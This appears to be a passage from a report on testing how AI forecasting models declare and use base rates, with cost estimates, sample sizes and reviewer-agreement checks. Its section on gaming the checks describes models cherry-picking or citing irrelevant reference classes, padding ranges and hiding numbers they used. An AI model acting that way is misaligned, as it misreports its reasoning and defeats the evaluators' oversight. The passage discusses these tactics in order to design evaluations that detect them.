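The test should also plant some invented counts in the questions. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives an example in which a model reads a passage about the Normans that doesn't mention how many settlements they controlled. When asked for the number, the model replies that the passage doesn't give it, but when asked for the total population "given that" there were 12 settlements of 400 people, it answers 4,800. On school mathematics problems, four fairly small models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out an unsupported fact when they could use it in a calculation.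 Madiraju notes that this can be ordinary conditional reasoning, since nobody told the models to reject such premises. A fair test would therefore ask the model to state the origin of every base rate it used, including those in the question. For an invented count, the honest answer would be that the user supplied it without a source.

### Cheap checks first, then samples

Most of the cost is in the recounts, so software should first catch whatever it can.

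| Check | Apply to | Rough cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Complete fields, possible percentages, consistent totals | Every declaration | Almost nothing |
| Working link, and the count appears on the page | Every declaration with a source | A few cents |
| Forecast before any reasoning | Every base rate that isn't in the prompt | One very short answer |
| Substituted base rate | 100 questions | 9 answers |
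| Spot check of ten cases | 100 declarations | About an hour of a person's time |
| Full recount | 10 of the declarations that pass the spot check | About half a day |

Getting a forecast before the model does any reasoning costs 50 to 70 times less than getting a full answer, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. If this early forecast matches the final one, the question is a good candidate for the substitution test. Asking for the base rate again in a new conversation is also cheap, but the evaluator learns little if the two base rates agree.

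The substitution test needs three versions of each prompt (the original base rate, the substituted one, and a control with an unrelated number) and three runs of each. For 100 questions, that is 900 answers. Do Rosario and colleagues paid under $900 for about 49,000 answers and judgements, or less than 2 cents each. Forecasts with long reasoning cost more, but even at 20 cents each, 900 would cost $180. If the true pass-through varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the substitutions are as large as a change from 22% to 78%, the estimated average will be accurate to within about 0.06.

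A sample of 96 declarations is enough to estimate the reproducible share, R, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points. The times in the table assume three minutes to look up each planned or actual opening date, so a full recount of 41 lines takes about four hours and a spot check of ten lines takes one hour. Spot checks miss some errors and so overstate R, but the full recounts can correct for that. If 70 of 100 declarations pass the spot check, and 2 of the 10 full recounts then fail, R is about 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The 100 spot checks and 10 full recounts would take one person about 140 hours.

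A smaller team could start with 30 spot checks. If all 30 pass, probably fewer than 10% of all declarations would fail. If 10 of the first 15 fail, the team has little reason to continue until the developer fixes the problem.

For honesty tests, more classes are better than more repetitions. Do Rosario and colleagues asked each of their 18 canary questions three times and treated the results as 54 trials. OpenAI's product answered 22% of them, with an interval of 13% to 35%. But if a product tends to respond the same way each time, there are effectively only 18 trials, and the interval is about 9% to 45%. With 100 uncounted classes, each asked about once, the interval for the same answer rate would be about 15% to 31%.

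### How models could game the checks

A model could learn to cite reference classes that are real but irrelevant. For example, a model making a forecast about a rail line might declare that 330 of 1,500 road repairs finished on time. If a public database confirms this, the count is reproducible, the error is zero, and the support ratio can be 1, but none of these measures tests whether road repairs are a good guide to rail lines. Pass-through would reveal the problem only if the model ignored road repairs when making its forecast.

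A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the reference class is apt, preferably without knowing the rate. The evaluator could show the reviewer the question and the membership rule but not the count, and also ask what class the reviewer would have used. The Actuarial Standards Board's rules already require actuaries to judge their comparison data in this way. If the reviewer's class gives a very different rate, the evaluator should report both.

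Requiring the model to state which cases belong in the reference class before it looks up any counts also helps. A model that tries ten classes and reports only the one that matches its forecast would then leave a record of the other nine. This works only if the system automatically logs the stated rules and the searches, and it can't detect a model that uses memorized rates to pick a matching class before it searches.

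The other measures can also be gamed. A model could give very wide ranges, which would push the support ratio above 1, so evaluators should also treat ratios far above 1 as a fault. It could follow every base rate exactly to get a pass-through of 1, so the target should be the expected value. It could also write "no count available" on the form while using "9 of 41" in its explanation, which the rule about undeclared numbers would catch.

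These problems would get worse if developers trained models to do well on the measures. Such a model might learn to write declarations that pass, just as the model in Google's experiment learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Evaluators should keep some classes and questions secret, replace them regularly, and compare results on them with results on the published ones.

### When checkers disagree

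Two careful people can apply the same rule and get different counts. The evaluator can measure this by having a second person independently repeat some of the recounts. Suppose one finds 14 lines and the other finds 16, with 13 in common. They agree on 13 of the 17 lines that either listed, or 76%. If 5 of the first person's lines and 6 of the second's opened on time, the rates are 36% and 38%, so the disagreement hardly matters, and both counts are far below 41.

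If the two lists have little in common, the membership rule is too vague, and the evaluator should record that the rule failed and leave the count out of R. These failures are also useful evidence, because a model that often writes rules nobody can apply isn't really describing a reference class.

### Good forecasts without a countable class

Some events have no useful reference class. In the summer of 2026, nobody could have counted how often AI had solved a Millennium Problem in similar circumstances, but forecasters still had to give a probability. A rule requiring a count would have pushed them to use a count of poorly matched cases.

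Under their professional standard, actuaries should use professional judgement when no relevant comparison data exist. A model should likewise be able to declare "no count available" and explain what its forecast is based on instead. Evaluators should score these declarations separately from the forecasts. A combined score would rank a good forecaster who worked on unprecedented events below a mediocre one who answered only questions with published statistics.
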